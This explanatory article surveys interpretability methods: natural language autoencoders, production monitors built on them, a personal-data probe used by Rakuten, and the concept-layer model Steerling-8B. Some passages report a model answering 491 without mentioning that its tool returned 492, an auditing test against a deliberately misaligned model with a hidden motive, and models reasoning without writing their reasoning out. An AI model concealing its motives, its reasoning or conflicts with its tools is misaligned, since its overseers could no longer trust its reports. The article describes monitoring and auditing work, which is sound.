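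Another of their cases resembles the refund trace. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A trace would show the mismatch between the tool's result and the reply. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which tracks the influence of autoencoder features through the model, supported this account.

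The explanations also contain many false statements. For example, one explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a source that does not appear in the text. General themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Readers can check statements about the prompt by reading it, but they have no similar way to check statements about the model's reasoning. The editing tests support only the parts of an explanation that someone has edited.

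The tool is therefore most useful for suggesting what to investigate. In the Russian case, the explanations showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with the tool but without access to the training data found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12% to 15% of attempts. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

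The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, explaining every token of a 1,000-token reply would take 300,000 tokens. In May, Anthropic considered that this required too much computation for long transcripts or large-scale monitoring during training. It released verbalisers for several open-weight models, so a company that runs one of those models can try the method.

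### Use in running systems

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were forming the basis of monitors it runs in production. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason for the work is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

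The team had long aimed to understand models completely but now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Anthropic also uses autoencoder features in investigations. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson) describes the usual procedure as finding a worrying transcript and then looking at which features were active in it.

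The Japanese company Rakuten has used these methods in a commercial product to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. With Goodfire, it set up Llama 3.1 8B to process each message alongside the main model, and trained a probe on Llama's autoencoder features to flag personal information. The training messages were synthetic for privacy reasons.

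Goodfire reports an F1 score of 96% for the probe, compared with 51% when it prompted Llama to find the personal information. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found. The probe's accuracy was comparable to that of GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, but it cost about a tenth as much as the former and a five-hundredth as much as the latter. On real messages, it also found more personal information than probes trained on raw activations, contrary to most earlier research.

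But a smaller language model that Goodfire trained for the task did just as well at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and did better when partial matches counted. Goodfire's main argument for the probe is that a company can add more probes to the same model at almost no extra running cost.

Rakuten's probe uses internal activity for monitoring and outputs a flag, much like an evaluator score. It can't explain why the agent gave a particular reply, because it reads Llama's activations instead of those of the model that wrote the reply. A customer of a closed service could use the same setup to check messages, but not to find out why the closed model refused a refund.

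### Language models built to be interpretable

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, argue that developers should build the means of explanation into a language model during training. This extends Rudin's case for interpretable models to systems far too large to read directly. They require an explanation to meet two conditions to count as faithful:

- Agreement: the attribution predicts how the output changes when someone changes the input or the activations, within a stated tolerance.
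- Validity: the changes used in the test are of a kind that the model met in training.

By these standards, a probe can fail on agreement because the model may not use the information the probe finds. SHAP can fail on validity because removing words may create text unlike anything the model has seen, as with the placeholders in Delaunay's test.

The language model Steerling-8B was trained to generate text by filling in masked words, so a prompt with a masked word is ordinary input for it. Masking one word at a time can still miss a cause that appears twice in the prompt.

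Steerling-8B also passes its activations through a layer of named concepts just before it chooses a word. The score for each possible word is a sum:

$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the score for word $y$, $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part not explained by any named concept. Suppose the refund agent begins its reply with "Unfortunately", which has a score of 4.0. The concept "return deadlines" might contribute 2.1, "consumer law" 1.1, and the unexplained part 0.8. Removing "return deadlines" at that layer would lower the score by exactly 2.1. The engineer could also ask for training texts that the model represents similarly, though similarity would not prove that the model learned the 14-day limit from them.

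The sum is exact, but a concept's name may not describe all the information it contains. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender, so its label would be misleading even though its contribution was correct. They also accept that their approach doesn't make the whole model understandable. The layers before the concepts are as hard to read as in any other model, so the engineer would learn that "return deadlines" led to the refusal but not why the model used 14 days rather than 30.

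Steerling-8B's concepts came from a purpose-built system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. The concept layer takes up 4% of the model's parameters. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

That comparison mixes any performance lost to interpretability with the effect of less training. Madsen and colleagues separated the two by training smaller models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale, and their measures of interpretability improved. If this holds for much larger models, the loss in performance would be minor. But a company can't add the layer to a model it already uses, and Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters,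 is much smaller than the models behind most commercial agents.
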